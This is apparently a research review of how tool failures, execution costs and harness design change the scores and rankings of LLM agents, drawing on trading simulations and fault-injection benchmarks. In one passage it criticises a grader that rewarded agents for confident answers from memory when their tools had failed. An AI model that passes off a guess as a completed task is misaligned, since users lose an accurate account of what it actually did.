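A basis point is a hundredth of a percent. If an order is for more than the permitted share of volume, the simulator cancels the excess. A buyer of $q$ shares pays

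$$p_{\text{close}}\left(1+\frac{\text{spread}}{2}+s_0+\kappa\frac{q}{V}+\lambda v\right),$$

where $s_0$ is a basic slippage of 2 basis points, $\kappa$ is the impact coefficient and $V$ is the trading volume. The last term is a tenth of the price range during the time step, relative to the closing price, and applies in every setting except near-ideal. A seller receives the closing price minus the same amounts. Suppose a share closes at $100 after moving within a $2 range. In the harsh setting, a small buyer pays 10 basis points for half the spread, 2 for slippage and 20 for the price range, or $100.32. All six settings add a commission of 1 basis point.

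Each policy started with $100,000 and made 12 decisions about two assets. Xue tested 12 policies under six settings in calm, volatile and crash-prone markets, with ten price paths for each market, which made 2,160 runs. Another 302 runs measured how much the language models' answers varied, bringing the total to 2,462.

To compare rankings, Xue used Kendall's measure of agreement. It takes every pair of policies and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree, then, with no ties,

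$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and rankings that agree on half the pairs score 0. Twelve policies form 66 pairs. In the volatile market, the near-ideal and default rankings agreed on 40 pairs and disagreed on 26, for a score of (40 − 26)/66, or 0.21. In the calm market, the score was 0.82, which corresponds to about 60 agreements and 6 disagreements.

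In the volatile market, the top five policies were all conventional under near-ideal execution, but four of the top five used language models under default execution. Neither ranking shows whether language models trade better than conventional policies, because the leading policies had similar scores with wide margins of error. The difference between markets in how well the two rankings agreed is also uncertain, since the 95 percent intervals for agreement overlap slightly, at 0.00 to 0.52 in the volatile market and 0.48 to 0.94 in the calm one.

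The default and limited-volume settings show how much of the movement in the rankings can be noise. The accounts were so small that no order came near the volume limit, so the two settings were practically the same. Their agreement with the near-ideal ranking still differed, at 0.21 and 0.27, because one language model gave different answers when Xue ran it again.

The choice of score also affected how well the rankings agreed. Xue ranked policies by Sharpe ratio, and with only 12 returns per run, a delay that alters one or two of them can change the ratio noticeably while barely affecting the final balance. When Xue ranked the same policies by total return, agreement in the volatile market was 0.70. Testing with more assets also gave steadier rankings. For 11 of the policies, agreement on Sharpe ratios was 0.24 with two assets and 0.85 with ten. The 0.21 figure therefore suggests that short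 tests are unreliable for ranking closely matched policies, but it is a poor estimate of how much friction reorders agents in general.

DeepSeek was one of the policies that earned more with friction, averaging a return of 7.6 percent under the default setting and 5.0 percent under near-ideal execution. Xue suggests that frequent trading was costly in such a short test and that friction prevented some of it. Savings on fees can explain only a little of the gain. Near-ideal execution costs 3 basis points a trade, so even 24 trades, each worth 70 percent of the account, would cost about 0.5 percent. Most of the gain must have come from the positions DeepSeek held. Friction may have blocked or delayed trades that would have lost money, or DeepSeek may have made different decisions after being given a different portfolio.

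Yao and Zheng, working independently of Xue, give a simpler example of a reversal. They tested four fixed strategies on ten large US stocks. Without costs, buying and holding came last, with a return of 120 percent. A scoring formula meant to imitate a cautious language model came first, with 147 percent. At a cost of 25 basis points per unit traded, the formula's return fell to 108 percent, while buying and holding hardly traded, so it still returned 120 percent and came first.

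Tool-using agents could change rank for the same reason. An agent that checks every fact with three searches may lead on a benchmark where searches always work, but it is more likely to encounter a failed search than an agent that searches once. The extra searches could also help it recover, so the number of calls alone doesn't determine which agent will do better. Xue likewise found that a policy's fill rate and slippage explained less than 2 percent of the variation in how far it moved in the rankings, so subtracting an estimated penalty from each score would not produce a reliable ranking.

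### Replaying the same decisions

Chance variation between runs can hide the effect of friction on trading agents too. Wang (2026) found in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) tested five models from DeepSeek and GLM. It paired 450 runs under ideal execution with 450 under stressed execution, matching the model, market and price path. Only 89 pairs, or 19.8 percent, contained the same decisions throughout, and all 89 came from one model that almost never traded. Among the pairs that diverged, 61 percent already differed at the first response, before execution could have influenced them.

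To separate execution from these differences, Xue recorded every model response and replayed it under both execution rules. Let $Y_{od}$ be the average return when responses recorded under rule $o$ are replayed under rule $d$, with 0 for ideal and 1 for stressed. The effect of execution on fixed responses is

$$\bar D=\tfrac12\bigl[(Y_{01}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{10})\bigr].$$

This is the Shapley value from the previous section with two factors, the execution rule and the recorded responses. Stressed execution lowered the return by 1.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.3), about a tenth of the 16.4 percent earned under ideal execution. The original runs differed by only 1.35 points because the responses recorded under stress happened to earn 0.35 points more. That smaller difference could easily be due to chance. All the simulated prices rose over the 24 days, so the result may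 not hold in a falling market.

An agent can appear robust to friction because it rarely acts. The model that rarely traded held no assets in 358 of its 360 replays, so friction cost it nothing. A customer-service agent that never called a tool would also have an execution shortfall of zero, but it couldn't book flights. Evaluators should therefore report the frictionless score and the number of tool calls alongside the shortfall.

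Replay also prevents the agent from adapting. In the earlier ranking study, Xue took decisions that nine of the policies had made in the volatile market under near-ideal execution and replayed them in the default setting. Agreement between the rankings was 0.56, so execution alone was enough to reorder the policies. When the policies could decide again, agreement fell to 0.44. That further drop may reflect adaptation or just new answers from the language model, and the experiment can't separate the two.

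For most other agents, replay would leave out even more. A recorded order to buy shares usually still makes sense after an earlier order fails, but a recorded flight booking does not if the search that found the flight returned an error. Replay can still show how much damage a fault does if the agent carries on with the same actions.

### When the assumed costs are too high

The execution settings in Xue's experiments are stress tests, and real trading may be cheaper. In *Trading Costs* (2018), Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz analysed $1.7 trillion of actual trades by a large investment manager in 21 countries over 19 years, and found costs roughly a tenth of what earlier studies had suggested. A backtest using the earlier estimates could have rejected strategies that this manager could have run at a profit.

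According to Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown*, the trades belonged to AQR, the investment firm where all three authors worked. AQR had an interest in showing that large funds can trade cheaply, but it also had records that outside researchers lacked. Its patience helps explain the result. Alpha Architect's *the best research paper ever written on trading costs* describes how AQR often placed buy orders near the lower quoted price and waited for sellers, which a trader in a hurry can't do. *Mutual Fund Trading Costs* (Busse, Chordia and colleagues, 2017) estimated that actively managed US share funds spent an average of 0.75 percent a year on trading and that large trades in small companies cost more, so no single cost assumption would suit all these traders.

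Researchers who inject tool faults can likewise exaggerate the shortfall by setting an unrealistically high fault rate, or understate it by injecting only brief timeouts into a service that often returns stale data. The right setting also depends on the agent's job, just as the right execution costs depend on whether a trader is patient or hurried. An hour-long database outage matters less to an agent compiling a report overnight than to one with a customer on the phone.

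## What arithmetic predicts from the failure rate of single calls

Engineers usually measure how often individual tool calls fail, whereas benchmarks score whole tasks. Converting one into the other is simple arithmetic, but the result depends on how failures are spread across tasks and what happens after each one. If 2 percent of calls fail, the success rate on tasks of 20 calls can be anywhere from 60 to over 99 percent.

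### Multiplying over the calls in a task

Suppose a task needs $n$ calls, each call fails with probability $q$ regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. Each call works with probability $1-q$, so the chance that they all work is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

At a 2 percent failure rate, Mia Li's four-call flight booking would succeed 92.2 percent of the time and a 20-call task 66.8 percent.

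These figures count only tool failures, but the agent may also fail for other reasons. If tool failures are equally likely on tasks the agent would otherwise pass and on those it would fail, the realised success rate is $F(1-q)^n$, where $F$ is the frictionless score. An agent with a frictionless score of 80 percent would then complete 53.4 percent of 20-call tasks, an execution shortfall of 26.6 points.

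*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate that the success rate falls to $s$ after $\ln s/\ln(1-q)$ calls. It falls to 50 percent after 34 calls if 2 percent of calls fail, 69 if 1 percent fail, and 693 if 0.1 percent fail. But in the paper's own experiments, accuracy per step changed during a long task.

### Recovery and retries

If an agent recovers from a share $r$ of failed calls, only the unrecovered failures make it fail the task, so the success rate becomes $(1-q(1-r))^n$. The table shows this rate for a task with $n = 20$ necessary calls, each with a 2 percent chance of failing at first ($q = 0.02$).

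| After a call fails | Unrecovered failures per call | Task success |
|---|---:|---:|
| No recovery | 2% | 66.8% |
| The agent recovers from 80% of failures | 0.4% | 92.3% |
| One retry; all failures are transient | 0.04% | 99.2% |
| One retry; a quarter of failures are persistent | 0.53% | 89.9% |
| The agent recovers from 80% of visible failures; a quarter of failures are silent | 0.8% | 85.2% |

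If every failure is transient, a call is lost only when the retry also fails, which happens 0.04 percent of the time (2 percent of 2 percent). If a quarter of failures are persistent, 0.5 percent of calls fail however often the agent repeats them, and another 0.03 percent fail twice by chance. In that case, further retries could not raise task success above 90.5 percent.

The share of persistent failures may be much higher than a quarter. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* classified nearly 14,000 failures reported on GitHub for MCP servers. About 91 percent were persistent, 8 percent came and went in bursts, and under 1 percent were transient. With that mix, one retry would raise success on 20 calls from 66.8 percent to only about 69 percent, even if every burst had ended before the retry. But few people report an error that disappears on the second attempt, so live services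 probably have a larger share of transient failures.

Retries help only if the agent or the harness makes them. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated a timed-out call 71.8 percent of the time, and GPT-OSS 20B never did. If all failures were transient and an agent retried at Sonnet's rate, its success on 20 calls would be 88.8 percent instead of 99.2 percent. Automatic retries in the harness would close that gap, but they are only safe for idempotent calls.

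Silent failures give the agent no cue to retry. The table assumes the agent never notices them, which is too pessimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91 percent of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59 percent.

Recovery can take several steps, and Wang and colleagues model this with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. If runs never recover from errors, about a tenth survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, about six-tenths survive. Because recovery is five times as likely as permanent failure, the agent recovers from five-sixths of its errors, and the simple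 formula gives nearly the same answer, $(1-0.03/6)^{100}$, or 60.6 percent.

Retrying a whole task helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a company's results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The company's agent fixed 76.1 percent of the bugs on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three, whereas three independent attempts would have fixed 98.6 percent. Yang blames the failed attempts, which stay in the conversation and mislead the model. However, an agent that started afresh each time also fell far short, reaching 49.5 percent within five attempts when independence predicted 86.7 percent. Some bugs are too hard for the agent, and Yang's data can't separate that from the effect of earlier failures.

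### Failures that cluster

Tool failures often occur in clusters, for example during an outage or when a tool has a persistent fault. If 2 percent of tasks run during a total outage and the rest have no failures, the average call failure rate is still 2 percent, but 98 percent of tasks succeed.

Milder clustering has a smaller effect. Suppose half of all tasks use a tool that never fails and the other half use one that fails on 4 percent of calls. Success over 20 calls is 100 percent for the first group and 44.2 percent for the second, or 72.1 percent overall. In general, if the failure rate $Q$ varies between tasks with an average of $q$, and calls within a task are otherwise independent, then

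$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-Q)^n\right]\ \ge\ (1-q)^n.$$

This holds because $(1-Q)^n$ is a convex function of $Q$, so tasks with reliable tools gain more than tasks with unreliable tools lose.

Failures can also be spread across tasks more evenly than chance would predict. A task with twenty calls, each with a 2 percent failure rate, averages 0.4 failures. If no task had more than one failure, 40 percent of tasks would have one and the other 60 percent would succeed. Without recovery, the success rate at this failure rate can range from 60 to 98 percent.

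Without retries, more tasks succeed when failures are concentrated in a few total outages (98 percent) than when the same number of failures is scattered independently across calls (66.8 percent). Retrying each failed call once reverses this order. It raises success to 99.2 percent if the scattered failures are transient, but success stays at 98 percent if the outages outlast the retry.

### Tests of independence on long tasks

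Most research on whether failures are independent studies mistakes by the model, so it is only indirect evidence about tool failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that direct measurements in deployed agents are scarce even for model mistakes. It describes one test that found a small positive correlation between errors at different steps in one of four conditions.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated how long a task each agent could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Under a constant rate, that length is a half-life, and the agent should complete a quarter of tasks twice as long. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal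 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

where $t$ is task length, $\lambda$ sets the scale, and $k=1$ gives a constant rate. For AI agents, $k$ was about 0.6. On tasks four times as long as the half-life, a constant rate predicts 6 percent success and Hamilton's curve 20 percent. On tasks a quarter as long, the predictions are 84 and 74 percent.

Ord concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve like Ord's can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. In the example with two tools, the runs that survive 20 calls mostly have the reliable tool, so the failure rate on their next call is 1.2 percent instead of 2 percent, although neither tool has improved. Repeated runs suggest that differences between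 tasks matter a great deal. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all runs of the same task by the same agent had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

However, a failure rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones, at least for the model's own mistakes. Zhao gave two small open models chains of calculations to do without tools, and compared their accuracy on the same opening steps in short and long versions. In one experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 did when it continued to step 48. The longer input explained much of the drop.

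Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster than multiplication predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks and treated the long tasks as four times the length of the short ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8 percent of short tasks, which predicts 33.0 percent on long tasks, but it passed only 22.2 percent. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 84.8 percent of long tasks, compared with a prediction of about 74 percent. The comparison is also rough because task length is based on how long a person would take. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls.

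A scoring rule alone can make it look correct to multiply single-call success rates. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested chains of calls in which each result determined the next call. On chains of six, Llama 3.1 8B made 57 percent of calls correctly when given a correct history, but 18 percent when it had to continue from its own earlier calls. The benchmark compared every call with one fixed sequence, and after a mistake the model had no way to discover the values in that sequence. The scoring therefore could not detect recovery, and none of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. When Noorain and colleagues instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the value the model had, earlier errors reduced accuracy by 15 percent for Llama and 32 percent for another model. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298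 steps, so the test could not show whether its errors would compound.

### Forecasts from multiplied failure rates

Warnings about agents often multiply the accuracy of single steps to predict success over a whole task. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the agent never corrects an error. *The Real Limits of AI Agents in 2025*, by the software company Serokell, calculates this way that 95 percent accuracy per step gives 36 percent success over 20 steps. tianpan.co's *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026) gives a similar figure, 59.9 percent over 10 steps. It calls this "the optimistic case" because it mistakenly takes the formula to assume that errors are recoverable.

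*The Delegation Cliff* (Pan, 2026) applies a 20 percent failure rate to 100 steps and gets a success rate of 0.00002 percent. The correct result is a thousand times smaller, but this error matters far less than the calculation's omission of recovery from failures. An agent that recovered from 95 percent of those failures would complete 36.6 percent of tasks, and one that recovered from 99 percent would complete 81.9 percent.

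Such forecasts also tend to count too many steps. The exponent should include only necessary calls. If 12 of an agent's 20 calls are necessary, success at a 2 percent failure rate is 78.5 percent instead of 66.8. In one run described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, the agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.3 out of 10 for task completion. An agent can't recall today's air fares, but it may be able to get them from a second search service if the first is down. Some calls in a log are retries. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. Using 80 as the exponent would count the agent's attempts to recover as further chances to fail.

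Multiplying a per-call success rate over many steps gives a pessimistic case for tool failures, not a forecast. Success can be slightly lower still if failures are evenly spread. A low tool failure rate doesn't guarantee task success either. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet had 4 observed failures in 1,170 calls. At that rate, 93 percent of 20-call tasks would finish without a tool failure, yet Sonnet passed a much lower share of tasks because a call can run without error and still do the wrong thing.

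### What to measure

Using the formulas on a real agent requires the number of necessary calls and five other quantities:

- **Failure rate:** the share of calls that fail before any retry, counted separately for each tool. It should exclude the agent's own invalid requests. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that runs with more call errors usually succeeded less often, but its count mixed invented tool names with errors during execution.
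- **Persistence:** the share of failures that are persistent, and how long they last.
- **Clustering:** the share of tasks that meet at least one failure. At 2 percent over 20 calls, this is 33.2 percent if failures are independent and 2 percent if they all come from total outages.
- **Detection:** the share of failures that the agent notices, with visible and silent failures counted separately.
- **Recovery:** the agent's recovery rate. An evaluator can't measure this by checking whether the final state matches that of a fault-free run, because in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3 percent of the time.

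With task-level records, an evaluator can avoid the independence assumption altogether. If a share $m$ of tasks meets at least one tool failure, and the agent overcomes every failure in a share $\rho$ of those tasks, tool failures spare

$$1-m(1-\rho)$$

of all tasks, however the failures cluster. If 10 percent of tasks meet a failure and the agent overcomes it in 80 percent of them, tool failures ruin 2 percent of tasks.

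## Experiments that inject visible failures

Multiplying failure rates predicts task success only if we know how often agents recover. To measure recovery, researchers have made tools fail on purpose, mostly with error messages and timeouts. Their results range from almost no loss to a 60 percent fall in average score. Much of this variation comes from how long the faults lasted and how many reached the agent.

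### Where the injector sits

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* introduces MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the harness and an MCP server. The harness treats it as the server and the real server treats it as the harness, so neither needs any changes. It handles each tool call in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and inputs.
2. It decides whether to cause a fault, and which one, using a seeded random number generator.
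3. It returns an error, delays the call, or passes the call to the real server and perhaps alters the reply.
4. It logs what it did.

MCP-Injector can cause six faults: an explicit error, a 30-second delay, a call that never returns, a result of the wrong type, and two degrees of wrong content. A seventh setting passes everything through unchanged. In 18 comparisons of scores with and without this pass-through, no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Like the injectors described earlier, it can't reproduce a booking that goes through but returns an error.

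*WAREX* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that use websites. It intercepts network traffic and can add common web failures, attacks or changed content to an existing benchmark without altering the agent's or the benchmark's code.

### Fifteen models that lost almost nothing

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks (excluding 24 with known errors) and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short answer.

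Their wrapper triggered a fault on each call with a probability of 0.2. Nine-tenths of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty results. If $A_0$ is an agent's accuracy without faults and $A_{\text{fault}}$ its accuracy with them, its fault robustness is

$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\left(\frac{A_{\text{fault}}}{A_0},\,1\right).$$

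Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA, which looks like strong evidence that agents cope well with failing tools.

However, the agents probably saw few of these faults. Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent may retry a failed call, but in their pseudocode the wrapper does the retrying itself. It tries up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and returns the fault only if all three attempts fail. The probability that a call returns a fault to the agent is therefore

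$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021.$$

At that rate, an agent that never recovered from a fault would still complete 92 percent of the four-call bookings it could otherwise complete, and would score 0.92 for fault robustness. The high scores are good news for anyone whose harness retries failed calls this way, but they are weak evidence of how the models respond when an error reaches them.

Rephrasing the instructions reduced accuracy more. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks leave few ways to go wrong, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA research question may pursue a completely different search.

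They find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than rephrased instructions. But the two results can't show which problem models handle better, because every run in the wording test had a rephrased instruction, while only about 8 percent of four-call runs in the fault test would have had a visible fault.

### Rate limits and timeouts

Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In most of the fault tests, the wrapper interfered with about 17.5 percent of calls and did not retry failed calls itself. With Gemini, performance fell by 7.5 percent for agents that used ReAct and by 10 percent for agents that used Reflexion, in which the model also writes down what went wrong before it tries again.

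Gupta then injected one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults injected | Successes in 80 runs |
|---|---:|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 78 |
| Mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the evidence is weak. Two more runs failed with rate limits than with the mixture, and four more than with timeouts. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four runs about one time in five. Also, in Gupta's published algorithm, a rate limit differs from a timeout only in its error message. A real service might keep rejecting an agent that retried at once, but this wrapper makes a new random choice at every call.

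ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67 percent). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retries work better, which is plausible, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

Gupta also advises readers to expect 70 to 80 percent in production from an agent that scores 90 percent on a benchmark, but did not measure any deployed agents to support this. In the simulation, the harshest combination of faults and rephrased instructions lowered the rate at which Gemini passed a task twice in a row from 96.9 to 84.0 percent. The same proportional loss would take 90 percent to 78, which gives some support to the top of Gupta's range but none to the bottom.

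### Scores that fell by 60 percent

The MCP-Injector experiment, published in October 2026, found much larger losses. It based its fault mix on 57,240 GitHub threads about 1,774 collections of MCP server code. Explicit errors made up 71 percent of the mix, wrong or malformed content 19 percent, and delayed or missing replies 10 percent. The experiment covered 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination ran three times without the proxy, three times with the pass-through and three times with faults, making 1,350 runs in total.

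A language model graded the answers. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the pass-through to 3.23 with faults, while the share of runs that ended without a timeout or crash fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Among tasks that finished under both conditions, the score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53, so an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline.

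This is partly because of how the injector applies faults. It picks a fault at the agent's first tool call, and a permanent fault affects every later call to every tool. Of the faults that occurred, 99.5 percent were permanent, so in most faulty runs the agent had no working tool to switch to. The score of 3.23 therefore largely reflects what the agent could do from memory or with corrupted results. An agent that had to find upcoming AI conferences scored 9.4 because it already knew about them. Scores fell by 97 percent on a task about current video-game trends, which the model could not have memorised.

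Agents rarely recognised that the tools were gone. The experimenters read the reasoning of the 120B model in one framework and found no case where it distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. It usually guessed that its inputs were badly formatted, then tried again with a small change or moved to a similar tool. In one run, the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. Both kept a similar share of their fault-free score, although the margin of error could hide a modest difference either way. The 120B model finished 91.1 percent of its faulty runs and the 20B model 95.6 percent, and about half of that gap already existed without faults. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher, at 3.68 against 3.26. Every tool was broken, so the larger model had few chances to show better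 recovery, and the result doesn't show which model would do better if one tool failed and another still worked.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Calls that return a fault to the agent | Does repeating the call help? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | About 2% | Usually | Little or none |
| Gupta | About 17.5% | Usually, after an error message | 7.5–10% lower |
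| *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* | Nearly all, in 88% of runs | Almost never | 60% lower |

Differences in how long the faults last probably explain more of the gap than anything else. Rabanser's and Gupta's wrappers inject failures independently at each call, so an agent that repeats a failed call will probably succeed. Retrying can't overcome MCP-Injector's permanent faults. Its designers based the mix of faults on GitHub reports, which over-represent persistent failures, so they call it a stress test.

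The reports also don't show how often tools fail, so an operator has to supply that frequency to estimate the overall loss from outages. In the 88 percent of runs with at least one fault, the average score was 2.72 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the same tasks and settings without faults. If a deployed agent met such an outage on 2 percent of its tasks, its average score would fall by 2 percent of the 5.43-point difference, or about 0.11 points. If it met one on half its tasks, the average would fall by about 2.7 points.

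Transient faults can also hurt performance on long tasks. *AgentCE-Bench* tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on filling gaps in a course timetable while randomly rejecting 10 or 30 percent of its calls. Without faults, the model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark's six subjects. At the 10 percent rate, a task with that many calls would have about 16 rejections. Performance fell most on timetables with more gaps and more misleading options.

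That test had only one timetable for each combination of gaps and misleading options, so the pattern is more reliable than any single score. The tools also limit how many queries an agent can make about each gap. If rejected calls count towards those limits, part of the loss came from agents running out of queries.

The benchmarks also score agents differently. τ-bench and Gupta's benchmark check whether the agent left the database in the right state. MCP-Injector's grader gives partial credit from 0 to 10, so its 60 percent fall in score isn't an execution shortfall of 60 percentage points. The grader can also reward the wrong behaviour. It gave 0 to an agent that admitted it couldn't reach its map service and offered another approach, and gave high marks to other agents that answered from memory. The first agent hadn't completed its task, but a user looking for a pharmacy would probably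 prefer an honest admission to a confident guess.

Finally, the experiments used different models. Rabanser and colleagues included models from 2026, while Gupta's were much older and the MCP-Injector experiment used a single family. Newer models may recover better, but these results can't show that, because the three experiments didn't test any one model on the same faults. Running Claude Opus 4.7 or a later model through MCP-Injector, with faults confined to one tool at a time, would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test's severity.

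### Faults between the agent and its model

An agent also depends on a connection to the language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes an injector that corrupts the model's replies and leaves the tools unchanged. It covers 65 combinations of faults and timings, with faults that include server errors, empty replies and replies cut to 30 percent of their length.

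Its developers tested several systems in which models cooperate or work in stages. The table gives the average loss in percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

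MapCoder, which passes its work along a pipeline, lost more than twice as much as the other three systems in nearly every case, whichever model it used. The developers also say that the systems rank identically with all four models, but in their own figures EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three. A fair reading is that MapCoder's fragile design did badly with every model, while the other three systems lost similar amounts.

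Truncated replies did more harm than server errors. The developers explain that systems notice a server error and retry, but pass on a truncated reply as if it were complete. As with tools, it mattered how persistent the faults were. When every reply was faulty, losses reached 62 points and the differences between designs disappeared.

A fifth system, Mini-SE, uses a single agent with tools and lost only 0.87 points. Its developers tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of real software tasks, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table. An agent that starts with a low score also has fewer points to lose.

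### Whether to blame the harness

A defender of frictionless benchmarks could argue that these losses should be attributed to the harness, not the model. Most benchmarks are meant to compare models, and ordinary code can retry a failed call without the model's help. Woo, Conde and Reviriego point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) that Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries failed tools up to three times, and that LangChain, a widely used agent framework, offers something similar. In Rabanser's wrapper, three retries cut a 20 percent failure rate to about 2 percent.

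The MCP-Injector experiment compared three harnesses: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the agent loop from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. Agents in LangChain lost about 4.3 points out of 10 when faults were injected. The loss was 0.9 points larger in the MCP-Bench loop and 0.8 points larger in the Agents SDK. Only the 0.9-point difference was statistically significant, and only barely, before any correction for multiple tests.

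The three harnesses led agents to respond to failures differently. In the MCP-Bench loop, the model lists new tool calls each round, and it tried a different tool after 68 percent of failures. The other two harnesses stop as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call, and their agents gave up on tools and answered after 44 to 49 percent of failures. Switching tools is usually sensible, but every tool was broken in this experiment, so agents in the MCP-Bench loop encountered more faults (8.6 per run, against about 2 in the others) without benefiting from the extra attempts. They might have done better than the others if some of the tools had worked.

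The software that runs the model can also change the result. Woo and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* using four such programs. The model reached the correct final state in 34 to 41 percent of runs with three common programs, and in 81 to 85 percent with the fourth, which Woo had written. One of the common programs couldn't read the model's tool calls, and the other two rejected some of its conversation histories. The gap of at least 40 points had nothing to do with failing tools, but anyone who compared a benchmark score from one program with real results from another could easily mistake it for friction.

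### How the error reaches the model

The harness also determines how a failure is presented to the model. A model receives a conversation as a series of messages labelled by source, such as the user, the model itself or a tool. Errors normally appear in tool messages. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether presenting the error differently would change what they did next.

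With the error in its usual place, five of the first six models retried a call after a temporary failure at most 37 percent of the time. The researchers then tested two changes. One removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in a message labelled as the user's. The other added a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Each change alone improved the next action in five of the six models.

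Removing the failed call from the conversation often kept Llama models from stopping when an error could not be fixed, such as a permission refusal. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95 percent of these cases with the usual format, but in only 2 percent with the failed call removed. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools even when explicitly instructed not to. The problem went away when the failed call stayed in place and the note and advice followed in a new user message. The 70B model then stopped every time.

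Woo and colleagues built this version into Woo's program and tested it on two benchmarks with injected faults. On ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B, for example, went from passing 3 percent of tasks to 43 percent. The researchers changed the position of the error and added advice at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to position alone. On permanent faults, an agent passes a ToolMaze task by stopping rather than by completing it.

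The same change had no measurable effect on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where scores moved by −1.1 and +0.5 points. Those tasks run over several turns and the grader checks only the final state, so one better decision may not be enough to pass. Some of them also hide a tool the agent needs, and the program includes no advice about missing tools because the right response depends on the situation.

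The program has to infer the kind of fault from the wording of the error, and it gave the right advice for only 30 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A harness given the true kind of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. Real harnesses won't always have this information, but a tool's developer could include it in the error message.

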